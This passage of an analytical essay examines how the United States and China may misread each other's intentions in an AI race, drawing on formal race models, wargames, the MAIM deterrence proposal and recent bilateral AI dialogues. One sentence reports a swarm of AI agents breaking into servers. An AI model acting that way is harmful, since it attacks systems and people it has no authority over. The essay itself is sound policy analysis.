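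A also has to consider whether B has misread it. If A is 73 per cent sure that B prefers restraint, it can tolerate only about an 8 per cent chance that B, if it does prefer restraint, will race anyway out of fear. Above that, the overall chance of B holding back drops below two thirds. So two countries that both prefer restraint, and read each other fairly well, can still end up racing because each doubts that the other has read it correctly.

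The political scientist Andrew Kydd analysed games of this kind in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. He defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it, and in his models a state cooperates only if that belief is strong enough. He also gives a reason to doubt that misreading explains most rivalries, which is that rational states that learn from each other's behaviour are more likely to reach correct beliefs than wrong ones. A lasting conflict is therefore some evidence that at least one side is aggressive. This result depends on states knowing how different kinds of government would behave. The second observer in the example applies Bayes' rule correctly but starts with a false picture of B's politics, so more speeches would make its error worse.

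### What formal models of AI races show

The best-known models of AI races are mainly about uncertainty over capabilities. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so a team can get ahead by cutting safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster.

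Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its own *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety, s, by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Beating a rival is worth se, where e is the enmity between teams, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster, which is an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if µ/(en) exceeds 1. More enmity and more teams both reduce safety. A higher µ increases it, because winning then depends more on capability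 and less on cutting safety.

The paper also works out what happens when each team knows its own capability and when all of them know everyone's. For two teams, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability (µ) | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
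| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous in every row of the table. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut back on safety. The result does not cover information about intentions, so it does not support hiding them from a rival.

Misread intentions could enter the model through enmity. If each of two teams wrongly came to believe that the other would use AI to dominate it, their enmity might rise from 0.5 to 1. With µ at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, the chance of disaster would rise from zero to 50 per cent. This extends the model of Armstrong and colleagues, who give every team the same fixed enmity and do not ask where it comes from.

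*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that are adopting a dangerous new military technology. It finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of victory. States that learn their capabilities are far apart compete less, which reduces the risk, while states that learn they are close have more reason to compete, which increases it. The second case may fit the United States and China better. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin estimates that the gap between their best models has shrunk from over a year to two or three months. If so, accurate news about capabilities could intensify the race even if the two governments understood each other's aims.

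Another model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, examines when states use a technology before learning how to make it safe. In this model, if the competitors are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind uses the risky technology only if it catches up. A government that exaggerates its rival's hostility might use the technology while still behind.

These models are arguments about incentives, and nobody has tested them on a real AI race. They also treat each state or team as a single decision-maker, so they can't show what happens when a government mistakes one faction in a rival country for the whole country.

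### The Intelligence Rising games

Role-playing games provide a different kind of evidence because players bring their own suspicions. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two others play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent.

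Each turn covers two years. Every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort without knowing what the others have chosen, and it can keep its own choices secret. Teams develop better AI and build up military, cyber and diplomatic power. A facilitator decides what their actions achieve, sometimes by rolling dice. A team that deploys the most advanced kind of AI must also roll dice to find out whether that AI is safe.

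In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying powerful AI. Some attacks were cyber operations, others used military force, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. The facilitators thought the side that was behind would feel justified in attacking, because no treaty guaranteed its independence once its rival had such AI. Cyber build-ups could be more destabilizing than military ones, perhaps because teams could carry them out in secret.

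Agreements to slow down or to develop AI jointly were rare and fragile. When teams reached one, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. No team delayed its final deployment over safety concerns, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. The games made Gruetzemacher and colleagues much more worried that an AI race could lead to direct military conflict.

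The games cannot show how likely any of this is in reality. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged what happened in it and wrote about it. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The rules also gave players victory conditions, which encouraged them to treat AI as something to win. In at least 39 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and they may have expected a dangerous race before playing.

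Most players were young, educated people from Europe and North America, and many were much more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. Players tended to portray China as at least as careful about safety as the United States. That portrayal is better evidence of how Western AI specialists imagine Beijing than of what Beijing would do.

The study also doesn't compare what teams believed about each other with what they were secretly planning, so it cannot show how many attacks came from misreading. In one example, China and Tencent attack because they have correctly understood that Alphabet, Google's parent company, is pursuing the most advanced AI.

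### From a feared lead to sabotage or attack

Governments have sometimes started preventive wars because they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) asks whether they might do so over AI. A government would have to believe that superintelligence could give one country lasting dominance, and that its rival was close to building it and meant to use it that way. AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft, and tests of its capabilities are often unreliable, so officials would have to rely more on guesses about intentions.

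In March 2025 Eric Schmidt, who had warned Americans about China's AI plan in 2017, proposed a way to deter such a bid for dominance. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. The paper called the idea *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. If a state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. Because every state would expect this, none would try. Sabotage could begin with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks and then physical strikes on data centres. The three thought the major powers already deterred one another in roughly this way.

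MAIM would depend more on reading intentions than nuclear deterrence does. A government can usually recognize a nuclear attack when it happens, but a data centre for training a superintelligence may look much like one that runs commercial chatbots. Officials trying to tell them apart would probably turn to speeches, budgets and commission reports. A Chinese analyst could cite the US-China Commission's call for a Manhattan Project, and an American could cite Eddie Wu's road map to superintelligence. Both would be weak grounds for an attack, but a government that dismissed every such statement might fail to act against a real attempt to build superintelligence.

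Fear of a permanent loss can make weak evidence seem sufficient. In another invented example, a government rates the harm from a rival's decisive lead at 100 and the harm from attacking to prevent it at 30. If the attack were certain to work, the government would gain by attacking once it put the chance that the rival was really seeking such a lead above 30 per cent. If the attack had only an even chance of working, the threshold would be 60 per cent. Officials who are persuaded that a lead would last forever, or that sabotage is easy, will therefore demand less evidence about the rival's intentions.

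Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a government would attack. Many leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not stop a large programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so it would be extremely dangerous for either to strike the other's data centres. They add that Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from an enemy with superintelligence. In that case, a lead in AI would be less decisive than many people fear.

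A crisis could weaken some of these restraints. The paper notes that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and that a government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. A crisis could also start over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Leaders might have to act quickly on large amounts of AI-generated information, with each side forming its own view of who was stronger.

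Fear can also make governments cautious. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, notes that American and Soviet leaders were most frightened during crises, yet neither side pressed the other as hard as it could have. In the Cuban crisis, Kennedy probably didn't need to promise secretly to remove American missiles from Turkey, and Khrushchev could probably have demanded more in return for withdrawing his own. Both men understood what a nuclear war would do. Leaders who are unsure what superintelligence could do may find it harder to judge when to stop.

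### Self-fulfilling races

A misreading can produce the behaviour that seems to confirm it. In the first example, the poorly informed observer starts racing against a country that would have held back. That country now gets 0 if it holds back and 2 if it races too. When it races, the observer concludes that its original reading was right. Each country ends up with 2 when it could have had 4, and neither has any obvious reason to look for the original mistake.

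Rendall and colleagues fear that this could happen between the United States and China. They do not think China is clearly racing to superintelligence, at least in public, but they think it may feel compelled to if Americans keep insisting that there is a race. They also point out that Washington has not consistently behaved like a country in a race, since it has repeatedly loosened controls on chip sales to China. Each government could therefore find evidence of the other's restraint.

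Precautions can have the same effect as threats. According to *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, what one side considers "reasonable hedging appears to others as aggression". One example is stockpiling chips in case a rival starts racing. Another is the proposal, which Dario Amodei supports, to build a lead over China and then use it for safety work. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar argument in 2024. Rendall and colleagues object that his plan assumed China would let the United States reach superintelligence first without attacking. Even if the Americans wanted the lead for safety, Beijing would have to trust them with a technology that it might not be able to resist.

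Belief in a race can also change a country's own laws. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the claim that a country has to give up safety rules to win. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that America would lose the race to China without it. The ban did not become law. If it had, a Chinese analyst could have seen it as proof that Washington would accept almost any danger to stay ahead, although many supporters also had commercial reasons to oppose regulation.

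Abiri argues that the sacrifice would not produce a lasting lead, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. If a lead is worth less, racing alone is less attractive. In the first example, lowering the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 2.5 would reduce the confidence A needs in B from 67 to 57 per cent. But a government that still believes a decisive lead is possible could respond to the shrinking gap by trying to move faster.

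Shared danger can also encourage restraint. If the risk of an AI disaster lowered the value of both countries racing from 2 to 1, A would hold back given only an even chance that B would too. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a study of competing firms, shows why danger might not have this effect. In one version of its model, a dangerous technology continues to threaten everyone after firms stop advancing it. Firms then stop only if the danger grows as the technology advances, however severe the danger is. Raising the danger at every level of the technology prolongs the race, because firms that already expect disaster have little future to protect. A government convinced that its rival will race regardless might reason the same way.

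There is little evidence that American talk has already pushed China into a race for superintelligence. Export controls have had a clearer effect on Chinese policy, but Beijing would have responded to them even if American politicians had said nothing.

### When both sides read each other correctly

The United States and China might race even if neither misread the other. The first example assumes that both countries would rather hold back together than win alone. If winning alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the game would be a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Trusting the other to hold back would not change either country's choice. An American who thinks AI will decide which political system prevails may well value winning that highly, and so may a Chinese official who thinks AI will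 end Western dominance.

Graylin thinks Washington is wrong to see the whole competition this way. He compares the commercial part to a stag hunt and the national security part to a prisoner's dilemma, both repeated over many rounds, so each side can respond to what the other has done. Repetition makes cooperation easier, but it helps much less if one round could be decisive, because a country that has lost for good cannot punish its rival later.

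Competition between companies, such as OpenAI and Google or Alibaba and ByteDance, could also drive the race even if Washington and Beijing understood each other perfectly. In Intelligence Rising, companies almost always raced each other when their research was public. Graylin describes Chinese AI companies as fighting one another to survive, and says neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before its breakthrough in January 2025. He adds that the Chinese state can still direct companies when it sees a vital interest.

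Jervis's article gives a way to tell real conflict from misunderstanding. If the Cold War had been purely a security dilemma, both sides would have wanted mainly to keep what they had, and much of the conflict would have disappeared if each could have read the other's archives. From the archives open by 2001, Jervis concluded that the root of the conflict was a clash of social systems. Soviet leaders were not planning an unprovoked attack on Western Europe, but they expected Communism to spread and thought it was their duty to help. American leaders would gladly have kept the world as it was, but they didn't believe that was possible, so they tried to weaken Soviet influence.

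When Kennedy and Khrushchev met in Vienna in 1961, each explained his position at length, which clarified their disagreement but did not narrow it. Khrushchev said that Communism would triumph because history was moving that way, and denied that the Soviet Union was imposing it on anyone. Kennedy replied that minorities backed by Moscow were seizing power in countries friendly to the United States.

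Even if two states want only security, they may not both be able to have it. Jervis calls this a "deep" security dilemma and gives the example of two countries that each feel safe only with the larger army. The same could be true of AI, where Amodei and Xi Jinping each want their own side to lead. If both governments feel safe only when they are ahead, understanding each other's intentions correctly will confirm their fears.

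Misreading did harm in the Cold War even though the conflict had real causes. Jervis found that parts of the arms competition resembled a security dilemma, at least from the mid-1960s. Each side tended to think the other wanted nuclear superiority for political leverage, when both were driven mainly by fear of falling behind. In Europe, the Soviet Union kept a large army organized for attack, although its leaders apparently had no serious plan to start a war there after 1950. The West had to assume the worst and developed more ways to use nuclear weapons, which threatened the Soviet Union. Better understanding could have made the rivalry less costly and safer without ending it. How well the United States and China read each other could likewise affect how dangerous an AI rivalry becomes, even if its causes are equally real.

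Governments can also err by trusting too much. In 1946 the Soviet diplomat Maxim Litvinov privately told an American reporter that Western concessions would only lead to further demands. Jervis doubts that anything short of an American withdrawal from Western Europe and Soviet influence over much of it could have made Stalin feel secure. A Western government that dismissed Litvinov's warning and offered concessions would probably have weakened itself without reassuring Stalin.

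The first example can also represent this mistake. Suppose an observer has decided that all hawkish talk in B is meant for a domestic audience and is equally likely whatever the government intends. Its belief that B prefers restraint stays at 80 per cent however many speeches it hears. If B is racing, the observer holds back and gets 0. This error could be impossible to correct if the first country to build superintelligence gained a lasting lead. Assuming the worst is no safer if it leads to a war between nuclear powers, or to an AI that neither country can control.

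## Attempts to reduce misreading

The United States and China have tried several ways to understand each other better, and each addresses a different kind of error. Talks between officials can correct a mistaken idea of a government's policy, but a delegation will not reveal an aim it wants to hide. Translation helps readers who have misunderstood a term or given a minor author too much authority. A commitment that the other side can check is more useful than either against deliberate deception.

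### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments' experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for the two countries' first official talks on the subject. The Americans raised concerns over the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). China's Foreign Ministry said it had taken a "stern stance" on American restrictions, as PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reported. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reported that the meeting produced no decisions or joint statement.

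In a Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that the discussion drifted into politics and trade because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The White House's list of participants only partly supports this account. China's delegation included officials from its science and industry ministries, its planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration, while the Americans came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Commerce had written the chip controls, so Chinese officials had an obvious reason to bring them up. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, thought it impossible to separate AI talks fully from the rest of the US-China relationship.

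The two presidents made more progress in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point, so this time the two accounts matched.

Neither government could check the other's promise, which makes it cheap talk in Fearon's sense. But MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither promise depended on the other. Each government already thought the policy wise, and they negotiated only when and where to announce it. Neither therefore had much to gain by breaking its promise, which makes the statement easier to believe, but the statement also shows little about what either would give up for the other.

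It addressed only the fear that a rival would let a machine launch nuclear weapons. It did not cover AI that detects missiles or advises a president, so a person could still order a strike because of a machine's false warning.

### The dialogue announced in 2026

Official talks on AI did not resume until Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the renewed interest to Anthropic's announcement in April that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep such models away from "nonstate actors". China's Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described a broader dialogue between governments and linked it to AI development and governance. He spoke before the White House had formally announced anything, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China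 AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI during trade negotiations in New York on 20 September. MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended a different arrangement, in which technical experts would take part and export controls would not be discussed. Bessent had called the 2025 restriction on Nvidia's H20 a negotiating chip, so Chinese officials had some reason to wonder whether AI safety was also a negotiating chip.

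Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, and each government published a list of results. Both promised a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but they gave the dialogue different names. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's new term for it. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it an "AI Dialogue" and never uses the American term. A Chinese analyst who saw only the American name and took "super intelligence" in its usual sense could conclude that Washington was trying to build a superintelligence.

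*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which also differ slightly on timing. The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and China's State Council wrote "in November 2026". The word "next" suggests that both governments counted an earlier conversation as an exchange, perhaps the one in New York.

Bessent said on 10 November that Trump and Xi's coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He wanted the two countries to exchange methods of testing models before release and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the 19 November meeting, reports that Xi said the countries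 should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It mentions neither the dialogue nor any agreement on military AI.

A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). His account is compatible with keeping AI "under human control". But "involved" might mean that an officer approves every strike or only that an officer switches the system on. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Both governments had made a narrower written promise in Lima. An American who treats Bessent's description as a Chinese commitment may later accuse Beijing of breaking a promise it does not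 think it made.

The dialogue does not appear to have met under its new name. A caption on Abiri's 24 November commentary in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next session as due that month, and neither government had announced one by early December. Officials may have talked privately in Shenzhen. Abiri welcomed the incident channel but noted that it would work only after something had gone wrong. He wanted the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

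### What an incident channel could correct

An incident channel guards against one country mistaking an accident for an attack. AI Safety in China's *China, US launch AI dialogue* summarizes a warning from a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing that a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into Chinese servers, as a swarm did with other targets in the incident that alarmed Dario Amodei, a prompt explanation from Washington might keep Beijing from treating the break-in as a deliberate American attack.

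The two governments have not said which incidents they would report. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), a commentary from a social media account linked to Chinese state television, called for the November session to settle what to report, how quickly, and what should happen if one side failed to report. It quoted someone involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying the September talks were too short for such details.

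Having a channel does not guarantee that anyone will use it. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary, according to the Pentagon. A message can also be false, because a government that had ordered a cyberattack would want to call it an accident. Regular reports of minor incidents might help, because if Beijing could confirm dozens of American reports from its own computer logs, it would have more reason to believe an urgent one.

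### Unofficial talks and shared terms

In what diplomats call *track two* talks, scholars and former officials can discuss subjects that serving officials avoid. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held a series on AI and national security since 2019. Participants also worked on a glossary that compares how people in each country define AI terms. The glossary addresses misreadings that arise when both sides use what seems to be the same word but mean different things. The Chinese word *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, is a good candidate for an entry, and "superintelligence" has become another.

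There is little public evidence that the glossary has changed how either government writes. In September 2026 the two governments used different names for the subject of their dialogue. But officials may be moving towards defining shared terms themselves. Yuyuan Tantian listed shared risk categories first among its hopes for the November talks, arguing that the two countries could not coordinate until they agreed on what counted as a major risk or a serious loss of control.

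Track two talks also produce agreed papers. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a New York organization, published one from an October 2025 meeting on the digital economy. Participants agreed that AI poses risks no country can handle alone and that both countries see it as a source of future competitiveness (NCUSCR 2026). Such a paper shows what people willing to meet could agree on, but it is much weaker evidence of the views of officials who stayed away. A government that learned about its rival mainly from these participants could repeat the Allies' mistake over Japan in 1918. The more useful result may be that participants go home and privately correct their own officials, but outsiders can't measure that.

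### Translation and source-ranking

Most American officials cannot read Chinese, so other people choose which Chinese documents they see. Translators connected with DigiChina, a project now based at Stanford University, produced a full English version of China's 2017 AI plan within weeks. CSET publishes translations of Chinese plans, speeches and articles and identifies the original author and publisher. Readers who doubted Eric Schmidt's account of the 2017 plan could use the translation to check what the plan said about 2025.

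But translation does not prevent exaggeration, as Schmidt's speech showed, and can even cause it by giving an obscure text a large foreign audience. Most Western readers of Valery Gerasimov's 2013 article read it in English and knew little about how it compared with Russia's official doctrine.

*Source-ranking* supplies some of that context. Before interpreting a text, the reader asks who issued it, whether it is binding, and whether it comes with money or a deadline. In China, a State Council plan or a ministry's binding rule ranks above a spokesman's answer to a reporter, which ranks above a *Global Times* editorial or a professor's interview. In the United States, a law or a Commerce Department rule ranks above a cabinet secretary's television interview, which ranks above a commission's recommendation or a chief executive's essay.

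The method can also be applied to a text that fits no single rank, such as the Yuyuan Tantian commentary. The outlet is close to the state and had spoken to someone involved in the negotiations, so the hopes it published for November are better evidence of Beijing's aims than a professor's guess, but weaker than the State Council's list of results. The same commentary quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested that his state could cooperate with China before Washington did. Chinese readers should not mistake his suggestion for American policy, since he has no power over the White House.

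Ranking sources by authority does not show whether they are honest. A senior official can lie in an authoritative newspaper, and a low-ranking document, such as a request to buy equipment, may reveal more than a national plan. The method works best at keeping readers from giving minor sources too much weight. Applied mechanically, it would encourage them to give those sources too little, because a new policy often appears first in the work of people with no formal power.

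### Perspective-taking

Even an accurate translation leaves readers to imagine how the other government sees the world. Deliberately trying to do so is called *perspective-taking*. It seems a natural remedy for the problem Jervis described, that people who do not see themselves as a threat find it hard to believe anyone could fear them. An American might ask how chip controls look to a Chinese planner, or a Chinese official might ask how the 2017 plan looked to the Pentagon.

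In *Perspective-Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (2024), the political scientists Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested whether considering the other side's point of view reduces the kind of thinking that drives a security dilemma. They ran parallel survey experiments with members of the public in China and the United States, comparing people who had been prompted to take the other side's perspective with people who had not. They found security dilemma thinking in both countries, and perspective-taking reduced it less than many scholars had expected. It could also make people more hawkish when they saw the other country as a threat to their identity or goals.

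That result makes sense because imagining a rival's perspective makes its motives more vivid without showing which motives are real. Someone who imagines the view from Beijing may conclude that Chinese leaders are frightened or that they want to push the United States out of Asia.

The experiments tested the general public with a short survey prompt, which is much weaker than years of professional training, so intelligence analysts might respond differently. Still, the findings are a good reason not to assume that empathy will calm a crisis. Analysts could instead estimate how likely a restrained government and an aggressive one would each be to give a particular speech, as in the stag hunt example. Little direct evidence shows that this improves readings of AI policy.

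### Commitments a rival could check

A costly signal can reassure a rival only if the rival can see it. Some possible AI commitments would be much easier to check than others:

| Commitment | What a rival could check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Build no data centre above an agreed size | Construction, cooling equipment and power supply | Several smaller sites working together, or computing rented abroad |
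| Release only open-weight models that pass agreed tests | The models themselves, by downloading and testing them | Stronger models that the developer keeps private |
| Admit outside evaluators | The evaluators' findings, if it trusts them | Models or records that the company hides from them |
| Report serious incidents | Incidents that its own networks also detected | Incidents that nobody outside the company noticed |
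| Slow the pace of progress | Release dates and the performance of released models | Progress inside the laboratory |
| Keep humans involved in military decisions | Published doctrine and some exercises | The software in use, which an army could change overnight |

The first commitment would probably be the most informative. A country that secretly meant to race would give up a lot by leaving large data centres unbuilt, and satellites could find many violations. But the commitment would be less informative if companies learned to train powerful models with much less computing power. The last commitment is closest to what Bessent described after Shenzhen, and it is among the hardest to verify. A public change in military doctrine, like Nixon's closure of a weapons plant, could be sincere and still look the same as a ruse.

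Some checks would themselves create security risks, because an inspector who can confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may also learn how to steal a permitted one or where to strike in a war.

MacCarthy and Schonander prefer an approach that avoids verification, Matt Sheehan's idea of "parallel" action. Each country tests its models and improves its safeguards for its own reasons, then tells the other what it has learned. Neither country's precautions depend on the other's compliance, so neither gains by cheating. This approach suits dangers that both governments already want to prevent, such as criminals using AI to make biological weapons. It offers much less reassurance to a government that fears its rival will race for military advantage, because neither side has agreed to give anything up. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to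 aim for limits on both countries' AI, which would need verification.

### Delay and deception

The main objection to dialogue is that a dishonest government can use it to gain time. It can hold meetings, praise cooperation and ask its rival not to do anything that might harm relations, while its laboratories keep working. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons while expanding its own programme. An American might fear that Beijing will use AI talks to weaken export controls, while a Chinese official might suspect Washington of using them to keep China behind.

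Talks cause no delay if nobody pauses anything to hold them. This is one reason MacCarthy and Schonander want export controls handled separately, and McGuire, who favours tighter controls, agrees that the controls need not prevent cooperation on safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials have also argued that talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This insight would be useful even if the Chinese delegation were insincere.

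This second argument suits an American audience worried about being fooled, but a Chinese official who reads it may decide to send less candid experts. What Washington learned could also make the race worse, since in some of the formal models rivals compete harder when they discover they are close.

The reply fails once one side makes concessions to keep the talks going. If Washington postponed a chip rule because of an upcoming meeting, or Beijing held back a military programme without any way to check the American one, a dishonest partner would gain from every further round. Meetings that include site visits are harder to exploit, but they still depend on what delegates report at home. In 1991 the Soviet delegate Ken Alibek saw that the American biological weapons programme was gone, but his superiors told the Kremlin that it still existed.
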